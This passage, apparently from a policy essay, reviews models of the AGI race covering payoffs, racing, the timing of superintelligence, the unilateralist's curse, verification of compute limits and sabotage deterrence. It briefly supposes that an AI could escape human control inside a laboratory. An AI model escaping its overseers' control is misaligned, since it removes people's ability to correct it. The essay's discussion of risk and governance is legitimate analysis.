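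Tan thinks a warning shot could still help if it led governments to change the payoffs. One way is for the winner to share the benefits. In the invented case, the winner would have to promise the loser about 49% of them for both states to wait as long as the planner would. Aschenbrenner also wants to share the benefits, but he would offer this only once victory was certain, which is too late to slow the race. Tan also warns that a state that sees its rival about to win may deploy its own unsafe AGI in self-defence. He further proposes that whoever deploys an uncertified AGI should forfeit a deposit, ideally worth 2D. He admits that no company or state could afford this for a global catastrophe, but thinks a smaller deposit would still deter a little.

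### What the cancellation depends on

Tan's result comes from the choice he gives each state. It can deploy first or let the rival deploy, but it can't bring about a world in which nobody does. Let r be the probability that the rival deploys if the state holds back. If it doesn't, there is no catastrophe. Holding back is then worth −r(1 − π)D, and deploying is better only if

πV − I > (1 − r)(1 − π)D.

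The severity of the catastrophe affects the decision unless r is exactly 1, meaning the rival is certain to deploy. In the invented case, the state deploys if it is more than 65% sure that its rival will. If the catastrophe is ten times worse, the state must be more than 96.5% sure. A leader who learns that AGI is more dangerous than they thought therefore has a reason to be more cautious, as long as there is some chance that the rival will stop.

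Tan acknowledges that greater danger produces restraint in some models. In one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon at RAND, mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan replies that their model describes leaders deciding whether to start a race, while his describes a race already under way, in which the rival is accelerating by default. That may be a fair description of the United States and China, but it is an assumption about the rival that his algebra doesn't support. A state that believes its rival is accelerating by default will deploy whatever happens, and its rival will expect this, so the belief can be self-fulfilling.

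The cancellation also requires the chance of catastrophe to be the same whoever deploys. Suppose the state can be first only by hurrying, which raises the risk from 20% to 25%, the same increase that a second racer causes in the earlier example of powers A and B. A rival without competition would take its time and run a 20% risk. In the invented case, deploying is now worth 75 − 250 − 10 = −185, still slightly better than the −200 from letting the rival deploy. If the catastrophe is ten times worse, deploying is worth −2,435 against −2,000, and the state does better by letting the rival go first.

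A difference in risk can also strengthen the case for racing. Tan considers states that each think their own precautions are better than their rival's. Deploying then has an extra benefit, which he calls the "saviour premium", equal to D multiplied by the difference in safety. In the original case, if a state believes its AGI would be safe with probability 80% and its rival's with probability 70%, deploying first is better by 170 instead of 70. It would be better even if the AGI had no value to its owner. The more a leader with this belief fears catastrophe, the stronger the reason to race. If the leader thought the rival's AGI was safer, at 90%, the same fear would count against racing, and letting the rival win would be better by 30.

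So the size of the catastrophe, D, is irrelevant only if the rival is certain to deploy and the risk is the same whoever wins. If either condition fails even slightly, a large enough D determines whether racing or holding back is better, depending on whose project looks safer and how likely the rival is to stop. Tan's model is therefore more useful for explaining how informed leaders could race than for predicting that they will.

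*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) gets a different result by letting one firm's decision to stop influence the other's. In its model, two firms develop a technology, and each can stop for good at any time. The risk of a disaster that destroys both firms stays the same or grows as the most advanced technology improves, and disappears when both have stopped. A firm that stops keeps earning money from what it has already built, but earns less if its rival carries on.

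Whether a firm keeps developing AI depends on how fast development raises its future profits and on the rate at which it risks a disaster that would wipe them all out. If profits grow by 30% a year and the disaster rate is 10% a year, a firm will continue even if its rival has stopped. If the disaster rate is 40%, it would rather stop, as long as its rival stops too. Fudenberg and Koh prove that if each firm can see immediately when the other stops, the race must end by a definite point, because a firm that stops there knows that its rival, now alone and facing the same rates, will stop as well. A higher disaster rate moves that point earlier.

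A race that ends in disaster becomes possible again if the firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, or if each suspects that the other will never stop. In both models the players are informed and a catastrophe would harm everyone, so the results differ because of whether one player can persuade the other to stop by stopping first.

### Racing for a prize of negative value

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), also models firms, each dividing limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while spending on safety lowers the risk of "doom" but delays arrival. Each firm chooses its best split given what it expects the others to choose.

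When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and AGI is more likely to end in doom if it arrives. A firm with many rivals has less reason to spend on safety, because that spending only protects it from causing doom itself, and it is less likely to be the firm that reaches AGI. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that the expected payoff to the firm that reaches AGI is positive below a critical market size and negative above it, but that firms race even when it is negative.

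An invented example with five equal firms shows how this can happen. Reaching AGI safely is worth 100 to the winner, and doom is a loss of 300 for every firm. If competition has pushed the risk of doom to 30%, reaching AGI is worth 70 − 90 = −20 to the winner. A firm that stays in the race has a one-in-five chance of winning, so its expected payoff is 14 − 90 = −76. If it leaves and the other four continue at the same risk, its expected payoff is −90. It therefore stays, although all five would prefer that nobody built AGI. If the risk were only 15%, reaching AGI would be worth 85 − 45 = 40 to the winner, and each firm would want to reach it even without rivals.

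Dziuda gave a similar explanation of the result to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work. She said a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it was in the market, so it may as well take part and hope to win. This is close to Tan's reasoning and is sensitive to the same assumption. If one firm's exit from the invented race lowered the risk from 30% to 25%, that firm would get −75 by leaving and −76 by staying, so it would do slightly better to leave.

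Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on the same critical size. In a small market, extra resources can make AGI safer because firms spend some of them on safety, but in a crowded market they make doom more likely. A government that limited computing power could therefore increase the risk if there were only a few firms. Dziuda suggests having fewer competitors and giving each one more support.

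Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one firm can convincingly commit to going more slowly and spending more on safety, its competitors should slow down too, and every firm can end up better off. A government project that put safety first might have the same effect on private firms. Aschenbrenner gives the opposite advice about restraint because he expects the other side to use the time to catch up. Judging by the NBER model, slowing down can also reduce the pressure on the other side to hurry.

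How a rival state responds to a slowdown probably depends on why it is hurrying. A slower American programme gives China less reason to cut corners if it is doing so because it fears an American victory, but gives it an opportunity to pull ahead if it wants superintelligence in order to dominate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's warning that racing makes rivals race fits a rival motivated by fear. A commitment to go slowly also has to be credible, which is easier for a firm than for a state. A firm can sign contracts that a court will enforce, or submit to a regulator, while a president who promises to go slowly can still start a secret programme.

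### What the players know

Everyone in these models understands the danger. Armstrong and colleagues' teams know the probability of disaster at every level of precautions. Tan's states know π and D, and Fudenberg and Koh's firms know how the risk changes as the technology advances. The firms in the NBER model can race even when they know that AGI has a negative expected value. None of these races depends on ignorance, so if the models describe the real race, fully informing every head of government about the risk would not be enough to end it.

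Briefing leaders on the risk could still change the race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that underestimates the risk keeps going after an informed firm would stop, which gives its rival less reason to stop first. Both sides therefore have to understand the danger, and each has to know that the other does. Briefing only Washington might do little good if American officials still believed that Beijing saw AGI as an ordinary technology. In Tan's model, by contrast, convincing both capitals that catastrophe would be worse than they thought changes nothing as long as each remains certain that the other will deploy.

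None of the models provides evidence about what real leaders believe. Tan notes that the race between the United States and China sped up in 2024 and 2025, while researchers were warning loudly about extinction, and he finds this consistent with his result. It is equally consistent with leaders having ignored the warnings or never heard them. A rival's offer to stop would help distinguish these explanations. A leader who understands the danger and races only because the rival is racing should want a mutual halt and make some effort to find out whether one is possible. A leader who turned down a halt that both sides could verify must have some other reason to race, such as doubting the danger or wanting the prize enough to accept the risk.

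## The view that informed leaders pursue AGI because they think the gain is worth the risk

Some leaders might reject a halt to AGI development even if every rival were sure to comply, because they want the benefits AGI could bring. It might cure most diseases and make people many times richer, and a leader who puts the risk of extinction at 5% may think that risk is worth taking. Economists and philosophers have tried to calculate how much risk such benefits could justify. They mostly imagine a planner who acts for everyone and has no rival. Their results therefore show what a well-meaning leader could conclude, though a real leader may want other things.

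### How much risk faster growth is worth

The economist Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asked when a society should accept a risk of extinction in return for faster growth. He scores a year of a person's life with a utility function:

u(c) = ū + c^(1 − γ) ÷ (1 − γ)

Here c is consumption as a multiple of today's American average, and being dead scores 0. The constant ū makes living better than being dead. The parameter γ sets how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, the formula becomes ū + log c, and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and when γ is 3, a quarter as much. For any γ above 1, the score can never exceed ū, however rich people become. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about six times average annual consumption and picks ū to match.

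In Jones's first model, AI raises growth to 10% a year and carries a 1% chance of extinction each year it runs. People have more to lose as they get richer, so society should run the AI only until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption (10% ÷ 1%). With γ at 1, that takes 40 years, during which consumption rises 55-fold and the total risk of extinction reaches one in three. With γ at 2, it takes 4.5 years, consumption rises by 57%, and the total risk is 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, society should never switch the AI on, even with γ at 1. Jones says he made up these risk figures to illustrate the trade-off.

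His second model is closer to a leader's decision, because society faces the whole risk at once when it adopts the AI. Suppose γ is 2, which makes the yearly score 7 − 1 ÷ c. It is 6 today and can never pass 7. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, so the average life lasts 100 years. Jones discounts later years by 1% a year for impatience, after allowing for births, and by another 1% for mortality. The total over all future years is then

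7 ÷ 0.02 − 1 ÷ (0.02 + 0.02) = 350 − 25 = 325.

If AI raises growth to 10%, the total becomes 350 − 1 ÷ 0.12, or about 341.7. A gamble on the AI is worth taking only if the chance of survival times 341.7 is more than 325, so the highest acceptable risk is 4.9%. Infinite consumption would bring the total to just 350 and justify a risk of 7.1%. But if AI also halves the death rate, so that people live for 200 years, the total rises to about 458 and the acceptable risk to 29%. Jones gives these limits for other values of γ:

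| γ | 10% growth, same lifespan | 10% growth, lifespan doubles | Infinite consumption, same lifespan | Infinite consumption, lifespan doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Longer lives make such a difference because extinction and early death both take away years of life, while extra consumption soon stops adding much. Two leaders who both accept the usual median forecast of about 5% could therefore still disagree about whether to pursue AGI. With γ at 2, that risk is right at the acceptable limit for a leader who expects only economic growth, and far below the limit for one who expects cures for ageing.

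In Jones's model, rich people should be less willing than poor people to gamble their lives on growth, which ought to make presidents and billionaires cautious, at least if they care mainly about consumption. But *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) suggests that the choice may fall to a few individuals with exceptionally low risk aversion, which would be a reason to set γ, the measure of risk aversion, at 1 or less. Jones finds that at those values, infinite consumption justifies any risk short of certain extinction. He considers this unappealing as a guide for society, but it may still describe how some leaders think.

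### Surgery or Russian roulette

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building AGI to a risky operation on a patient who will die without it, whereas opponents often compare it to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure the diseases and the ageing that kill most of them. The paper considers only people who are alive now.

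His simplest calculation assumes that the average person has 40 years left, and that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it kills everyone with probability x, people gain years on average as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true when x is below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%, or 67% if those lives were also twice as good.

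The 97% limit depends on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. If people discount the future by 3% a year, Bostrom's assumptions give a limit of about 44%, because most of the extra years are centuries away. The 97% also depends on valuing 1,400 years of life 35 times as much as 40. Bostrom grants that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once.

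Both Jones's second model and this calculation compare launching now with never launching, but a leader could also wait. If safety research is making progress, a few years' delay might remove much of the danger and keep most of the gain. Jones accepts that waiting may be best until the risk stops falling. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extended Jones's model to allow for pauses and, after correcting the code in 2025, found cases in which some pause was optimal.

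Bostrom studies the wait directly. Every year of delay costs lives, since about 2.5% of people die, but it also lowers the risk of the launch. Leaving out discounting, his assumptions imply that people gain the most years if the launch comes when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + λ),

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1 ÷ 40), m₁ is the death rate after it (1 ÷ 1,400), and λ is the rate at which research shrinks the risk. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, λ is about 0.105 and the launch should come at a risk of 18.6%. If the risk halves each year, λ is about 0.693 and the launch should come at 3.4%. The last two columns below show the chance that a person alive today lives to see a successful launch.

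| Risk today | Yearly fall in the risk | Best wait | If launched today | If launched after the wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 80% | 80% |
| 20% | 50% | 2.6 years | 80% | 91% |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 50% | 64% |
| 50% | 50% | 3.9 years | 50% | 88% |

So delay can keep most of the gain, but only if safety work is fast or the initial risk is high. In the first row, waiting hardly helps, because deaths from ordinary causes offset nearly all the benefit of safety research. By these figures, a leader who puts the risk at 50%, expects research to halve it every year and has no rival should wait almost four years, even if they care only about people now alive.

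Bostrom thinks the best time for a pause is after engineers have a finished system to study, when he expects safety work to speed up for a year or so and then slow down. In one version of his model, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months, then 25% for a year and 5% after that, and a planner who starts at a risk of 20% should wait 1.3 years. In other versions, the planner should speed up AGI's arrival by years and then pause. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Until the last year or two, a president who followed this advice would look like one who was racing.

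A government may not manage to stop at the right moment, as a planner can. Bostrom warns that a pause might come too early, push the work into military programmes, or become permanent. He says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, but readers have still taken it as an argument for going ahead. Clark (2026) headed his summary of the paper in *Import AI 445* "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it". Clark co-founded Anthropic, so at least one person who helps to run an AI company has read the case for accepting the risk. The mathematician Haggstrom also read the paper as mostly favouring speed, and called that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

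### Whose lives count

A leader who takes this gamble takes it for eight billion people, nearly all of whom have no say. Bostrom's comparison with surgery is weak here because a surgeon asks for the patient's consent. He would probably reply that delay also kills people who never agreed to it, since they die of cancer or old age while the work is on hold. But many people think causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one, and governments usually need a stronger justification for causing one.

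People would also disagree about when to launch. Bostrom points out that the old and the sick should want superintelligence sooner than the young and healthy, since they may not live to see a later launch. By the formula above, if the risk falls by a tenth each year, a person with ten years left to live should want to launch once it reaches 48%, while one with 60 years left should wait until it reaches 13%. An elderly president who considered only their own lifespan would therefore launch much earlier than most voters' interests would justify. Bostrom thinks old people's concern for their grandchildren and young people's concern for their grandparents roughly cancel out.

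Averaging over lifespans has another odd result. If a launch was certain to kill 95 of every 100 people and let the other five live 1,400 years, the average would be 70 years, which is more than 40. Few people would accept that trade. Jones raises a related worry about his own model, which treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Many people think the risk of extinction is worse, and he says a planner who agreed would set a lower limit.

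Part of the harm of extinction is the loss of everyone who would have lived later, which Bostrom's calculation deliberately leaves out. He acknowledges that including them could change the answer, and cites his 2003 paper, which found that even very long delays can be best if they lower existential risk. Jones tested the effect of giving the future more weight. If AI brings infinite consumption but does not lengthen lives, the acceptable risk at γ = 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1%. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would live longer too.

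That second result depends on assuming that humanity either takes the gamble now or keeps today's death rate for ever. If ordinary medicine or a safer AI fifty years later could also provide the longer lives, future generations would lose little by waiting and could lose everything if the gamble failed, so counting their interests would favour a long delay.

What leaders will do depends more on whether they give weight to future people than on whether they should. Elected politicians rarely plan for people who will be born a century from now. If presidents reason like Bostrom's planner, more from habit than from philosophy, they will accept more risk than a planner who gives future generations equal weight.

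### The "safer hands" argument

A person who thinks the risk is far too high can still find a reason to build AGI. If someone is going to build it soon anyway, it seems better for the builder to be someone who fears it. A worried developer would spend more on safety and stop sooner at signs of danger. With one of the best models, they could also do research that outsiders can't, and governments would listen to them when writing the rules. Tan's "saviour premium" rests on the same belief, applied to states.

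Suppose the existing developers would run a 25% risk of catastrophe, and a more careful newcomer would run 15%. If the newcomer has a one-in-four chance of finishing first, joining lowers the overall risk to 22.5%. But a new competitor may also make everyone hurry. If that adds three percentage points to each developer's risk, including the newcomer's, the overall risk rises to 25.5%, which is higher than if the newcomer had stayed out. Joining reduces the risk only if the hurry adds less than 2.5 points, and the founder has to estimate this before starting the company. The later actions of founders who argue that joining reduces the risk are some evidence of whether they believed it.

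Several founders can each believe that they are the most careful, and at most one of them can be right. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explain why the wrong ones are likely to act. They consider a group of people who all want what is best for everyone, each of whom could take some step alone. Each estimates the value of the step, with a random error. If the step is harmful, most of them will see that, but only one has to misjudge it for the step to happen. If each has a probability p of making that mistake, the probability that at least one of N people acts is

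1 − (1 − p)^N.

Suppose the true risk of an AGI project is 20%, and all the leaders agree that it is worth building only if the risk is below 10%. Their estimates are right on average but vary, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. One leader deciding alone has a 16% chance of wrongly going ahead. With four leaders, the chance that at least one does is about 50%, and with five it is 58%. The ones who go ahead believe, on average, that the risk is about 5%. They could all be honest, well informed and unbiased.

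A leader who knows about the curse can allow for it. Before acting, they can ask why the others haven't acted, and require a higher estimate of the project's value than they would if only they could act. In an example from Bostrom and colleagues, where good and bad projects are equally common, each of four people should act only if the project looks at least one standard deviation better than break-even. The group could also vote. If the five leaders above followed the majority, the chance of wrongly going ahead would drop from 58% to about 3%.

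A vote among AI companies would still be skewed toward pursuing AGI, since people who thought it too dangerous mostly never founded one. Bostrom and colleagues describe this problem in general terms, and suggest that the vote might need to include people who chose not to acquire the ability to act, or everyone the decision affects. Their suggestion comes close to the demand for consent.

Founders who believe AGI would be safer in their hands could object that the curse doesn't apply to them, because Bostrom and colleagues assume that a step has the same value whoever takes it. But these founders have to estimate how much more careful they are than everyone else, and this estimate can be wrong too. If 20 people consider founding a safety-minded company, the ones who do it will mostly be those with the highest opinion of their own caution.

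The curse is weaker if leaders make the same mistakes. If all five in the example read the same reports and shared one error, the chance of a wrong decision would be 16%, no higher than for one leader, though voting wouldn't lower it either. The other main objection is historical. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* argues that people who acted against the consensus have usually done good. Bostrom and colleagues concede that the record doesn't clearly support their principle, but suggest that people may remember the successes better than the failures. The record is also a poor guide to extinction, because people could learn from earlier mistakes and usually repair some of the damage.

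Their own example of the physicist Joseph Rotblat is a closer parallel to AGI. In 1939 he realised that an atomic bomb might be possible and resolved to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany would build one, so he confided in colleagues, which set off the British bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat. Rotblat understood the danger of the weapon very well but misjudged the rival. The safer hands argument is open to the same mistake because it assumes that others will certainly build AGI.

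### Whether warnings increase the appetite for AGI

A president who is warned that AGI could out-plan, out-persuade and out-hack any human organisation may conclude that it would be the most useful weapon ever made. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom lists this among the ways that campaigning for a pause could backfire, since drawing attention to the technology's strategic importance could intensify competition between states.

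A warning about AGI could lead a president to build it even without a rival. For example, a president might at first think of AGI as slightly better software, worth 5 and costing 10 to build, with no risk of catastrophe, and so see no reason to fund it. A briefing then convinces the president that AGI would be worth 100, that a catastrophe would be a loss of 300, and that the risk is 20%. The expected value of building AGI is now 80 − 60 − 10 = 10, so the president starts a programme. If the briefing had put the risk at 25%, the expected value would have been 75 − 75 − 10 = −10, and the president would have left AGI alone. A warning can therefore backfire when it convinces a leader of AGI's power more than of its danger. This may be common, because anyone can see AI systems becoming more capable, while loss of control is still a prediction.

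The best-known official proposal to build AGI fits this worry, but is weak evidence for it. In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI the first of its 32 recommendations to Congress. According to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, the commission defined AGI as systems at least as good as humans in every cognitive domain, which would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". Neither the call for the programme nor this definition mentions any danger from AGI itself. USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) claims in its abstract that whichever country secures a lead in key technologies will tip the balance of power. Axios (2025), introducing an interview with two commissioners, linked the proposal to a broad desire in both parties to outcompete China.

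The commissioners imagined a machine better than the best human minds at everything, and asked which country would own it. If they had also accepted the argument that such a machine would be dangerous, they would have asked whether its owner could control it. They may never have heard that question, or may have heard it and thought the risk too small to mention. If they had never heard it, they are an example of the ignorance that Yudkowsky and Soares describe. They would be an example of a warning that backfired only if warnings about AI had first persuaded them that AGI was worth having.

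## The view that informed leaders hold back only if rivals verifiably do

On this view, understanding the risk makes leaders willing to accept limits on AGI development, but only if those limits bind their rivals too. A president who would refuse to stop alone might still sign a treaty that stopped everyone. In the two-power example, this is true of any leader who puts the risk between about 22% and 88%, because each side then wants to match what the other does.

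Two leaders who understand the danger and would prefer a halt can still end up racing. Suppose the leaders of A and B both put the risk at 40%, so that each does better by holding back if they are at least 44% confident that the other will. But each also thinks there is a 70% chance that the other puts the risk at only 10% and will race regardless. Neither can then be more than 30% confident that the other will hold back, so both race. Speeches about extinction wouldn't convince either of them that the other takes the danger seriously, since a president who only wanted the rival to slow down would give the same speech. An offer to admit foreign inspectors is better evidence, because inspections would harm a state that was cheating far more than an honest one.

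### How quickly cheating has to come to light

Each side also has to learn of cheating in time to respond. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, calculate how much time that is. In their earlier model, *Racing to Ruin*, slow detection led to a war of attrition, in which each firm kept going in the hope that the other would stop first. In the new model, the two firms can speed up or slow down whenever they like, instead of having to stop for good. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, slower than the firms' top speed. The firms are safe while the more advanced firm's AI stays within what safety research can handle. Once it gets ahead, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. "Racing" means developing at top speed, and "pacing" means keeping level with safety research.

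In an invented example, safety research moves at half the firms' top speed. At top speed, a firm's own progress adds 120 percentage points to its annual profit growth, and its rival's progress subtracts 80. Profits grow by 40% a year if both firms race, and by 20% if both pace, keeping to the speed of safety research. Racing together adds 20 points of growth, so if the disaster rate is below 20% a year, both firms prefer a race and no agreement to pace can last.

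A leading firm that slows down alone gives up 60 points of growth while its rival catches up. At disaster rates between 20% and 60%, it is therefore willing to slow down only if it expects its rival to do the same once they are level. In this range, both firms slowing down and both racing are stable outcomes, as in a trust dilemma. Above 60%, the leading firm would slow down even if its rival never did, because it avoids the danger for as long as its lead lasts.

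If the disaster rate stays constant once AI has outrun safety research, the two borders are

(1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α,

where g is the speed of safety research as a share of top speed, α is the growth a firm gains from its own progress, and β is the growth it loses to its rival's. Raising g from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the borders from 20% and 60% to 8% and 24%. Faster safety research makes restraint easier because firms that keep level with it give up less growth.

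So far each firm has seen immediately what the other is doing. In reality a company may use a new model privately for months before releasing it. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a delay before a rival can see a firm's progress. A cheat can race unnoticed during the delay and keep the lead it has built, even if the rival then races too. Suppose the disaster rate is 30% and firms discount future profits by 50% a year. Pacing is then worth 3.33 times a firm's present annual profit, while cheating is worth 2.5 times that profit plus the delay in years. Cheating pays once the delay is longer than about 0.83 years, or ten months. The same calculation for other disaster rates gives these limits:

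| Disaster rate once AI outruns safety | Longest delay at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| Below 20% a year | None: pacing fails even without a delay |
| 25% | 5 months |
| 30% | 10 months |
| 40% | 22 months |
| 50% | 3.5 years |
| 60% or more | Any delay |

Leaders who think AI is very dangerous can therefore accept weak verification, while those who think it is only fairly dangerous need to detect cheating within months. In this example, briefings that raised both sides' estimate of the disaster rate from 25% to 40% would help an agreement as much as detecting cheating four times faster.

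The players are firms that care only about profit, though Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China. They note that firms which also counted the losses to society would find pacing easier to sustain. The version with a delay is too optimistic in treating a model as harmless until its release, since an AI could escape human control inside the laboratory. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that the firms agree on how far safety research has got, which real leaders may not. They suggest that firms shorten the delay by giving access to an outside evaluator such as METR, which tests advanced AI systems.

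### When openness makes a race more dangerous

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, knowing how far a rival has got can make a team less careful. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, extend that model to races between states in which luck plays a part. A state's performance, k, is still its capability minus its precautions, but the better performer no longer wins for certain. State i beats state j with probability

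e^(m × kᵢ) ÷ (e^(m × kᵢ) + e^(m × kⱼ)).

The parameter m measures how much a small lead improves a state's chance of winning. When m is 0, the race is a coin toss. Suppose two states are equally capable and one cuts its precautions by 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its chance of winning rises from 50% to 55% if m is 2, but to 88% if m is 20. Races with a higher m are usually more dangerous because cutting precautions improves a state's chances more.

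Making capabilities public has two opposite effects. States that find they are far apart compete less, since the weaker one has little hope of winning and the stronger one has room to be careful. States that find they are close cut their precautions sharply. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect is usually stronger, so openness lowers the risk unless the race is very decisive, meaning that a small advantage greatly improves a state's chance of winning. In the case they plot, openness is more dangerous than secrecy when m, the measure of decisiveness, is above 6. At that level, cutting precautions by 0.1 would give one of two equal states a 65% chance of winning. Many people who expect superintelligence to bring sudden military dominance also expect a lead of a few months to decide the race. In such a race, publishing each side's progress could do harm.

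Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with the Cold War. In the late 1950s the US Air Force thought the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles and would have hundreds by 1959. The United States hurried, and by the time it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviets had 4. Accurate information might have prevented that rush. But the launch of the satellite Sputnik in October 1957 revealed that the Soviets were slightly ahead in space, and President Eisenhower, who had not treated speed as a priority, revived a delayed American satellite project. Both effects can happen, but two chosen examples can't show which is more common. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a laboratory experiment with the result its title describes. If states behave the same way, telling one that it is losing could make it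 more reckless.

The two models differ on openness mainly because they give the players different choices. Each state in the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues sets its precautions once, so it cannot promise to be careful on the condition that its rival is too. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can make that promise, but they need information to enforce it. Publishing progress before there is an agreement could therefore speed up a close race, while the same information could help keep an existing agreement in force. Inspectors might avoid some of the danger by reporting only whether each side is within the agreed limit, not how close it is to AGI.

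Governments could share safety research instead of information about their progress. Rendall and colleagues think that if one state solved the alignment problem and published the solution, others would probably adopt it, and that sharing such work signals a wish to avoid a race. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), however, warns that joint work may also expose secrets or help a rival build more powerful AI. For example, a study of how AI could attack a country's digital infrastructure may require details of that infrastructure, which few governments would give to a rival. *The IAEA Solution* models a trade in which the weaker side gives up a dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can hold without outside enforcement because each side loses something by breaking it. When the benefit of leading is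 large, though, the pact works only for some sizes of the gap between the two sides.

### Ways to check a limit on training

An agreed limit on AI training would probably cap computing power, because outsiders can observe it more easily than ideas. The largest training runs need many thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make, and as much electricity as a large town.

Inspectors could start by counting the chips. Manufacturers would report each sale, and owners would register each chip's location and let inspectors check a sample. This would miss chips that a country had stockpiled before the count began, smuggled in, or made in an undeclared factory. A country could also rent registered chips abroad through a front company.

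Satellites and records of power use can reveal large data centres without the owner's help. But from outside, a data centre training a forbidden model looks much like one running models for millions of customers. A state could also spread a training run over many smaller sites, though this would slow training somewhat, or hide a data centre inside a steelworks or a military base.

Inspectors need access to the site or the chips to find out what the chips are doing. Devices on the chips could record samples of the work, and inspectors could rerun parts of a declared training run to see whether the results match. If they do, the owner probably described that run honestly. Inspectors would learn nothing about chips outside the scheme, though, and a state with physical control of the hardware may find a way to tamper with the devices. Inspections would also give foreigners access to some of the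 country's most valuable secrets, so a government that feared theft might refuse.

Evidence of violations could also come from people. Inspectors could interview engineers, treaties could protect those who report violations, and spies would keep looking in any case. A secret project on this scale would need hundreds of skilled staff, some of whom might talk. But a government can divide the work so that few people know its purpose, and threaten anyone who speaks. Relying on people probably works less well in a dictatorship, so a democracy that made an agreement with one would have more reason than its rival to worry about cheating.

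All these methods share a weakness, because a cap on computing power becomes looser as researchers find more efficient techniques. If the computing power needed for a given system halves each year, a run one-eighth the size can produce the same system after three years. Negotiators would have to keep lowering the cap or limit the research too, and a few people with a small number of chips can do much of that research unseen.

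Imperfect verification can change a leader's decision. In the two-power example, a leader who puts the risk at 25% needs to be about 85% confident that the rival is complying before holding back, while one who puts it at 40% needs only 44%. Suppose inspections would catch a cheating rival 80% of the time. If a leader starts out 50% confident in the rival, a clean report raises that to 83%. This is just short of what the leader at 25% risk needs, and the leader at 40% would have held back without inspections. If the starting confidence is 20%, a clean report raises it to 56%, which is enough for the leader at 40% risk to hold back but far short of enough for the one at 25%.

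### Sabotage in place of trust

A state that doubts a rival's promises could threaten to sabotage the rival's project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect the great powers to end up with such threats whether or not they plan to. They reason that a rival's superintelligence would endanger everyone's survival if the rival lost control of it, and would put everyone else's survival at the rival's mercy if the rival kept control. A state that sees this coming will disable the project before it succeeds, and a rival that expects this has little reason to start. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that deterred nuclear attack.

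*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests this could be where the world is heading by default. It describes measures that escalate from cyberattacks and corrupting a rival's model to destroying data centres or chip factories. The precedents it cites include American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. These show that states are willing to sabotage a weapons programme they fear, but North Korea still acquired nuclear weapons. China could also retaliate with far more force than North Korea or Iran, so the United States may be more hesitant to sabotage its projects.

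*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* points out that the threat works only if each side can see what the other is building and is able to stop it. Deterrence therefore needs much of the same information as a treaty, but without inspectors to collect it. A state also has to decide which projects are dangerous enough to attack. Suppose one large AI project in 50 is a real bid for superintelligence, and spies raise the alarm about 90% of the real bids and 5% of the harmless projects. Out of 1,000 projects, they would raise the alarm about 18 of the 20 real bids and 49 of the 980 harmless projects, so nearly three-quarters of the alarms would be false. A government that acted on every alarm would regularly attack ordinary businesses, but it might act too late if it waited for certainty.

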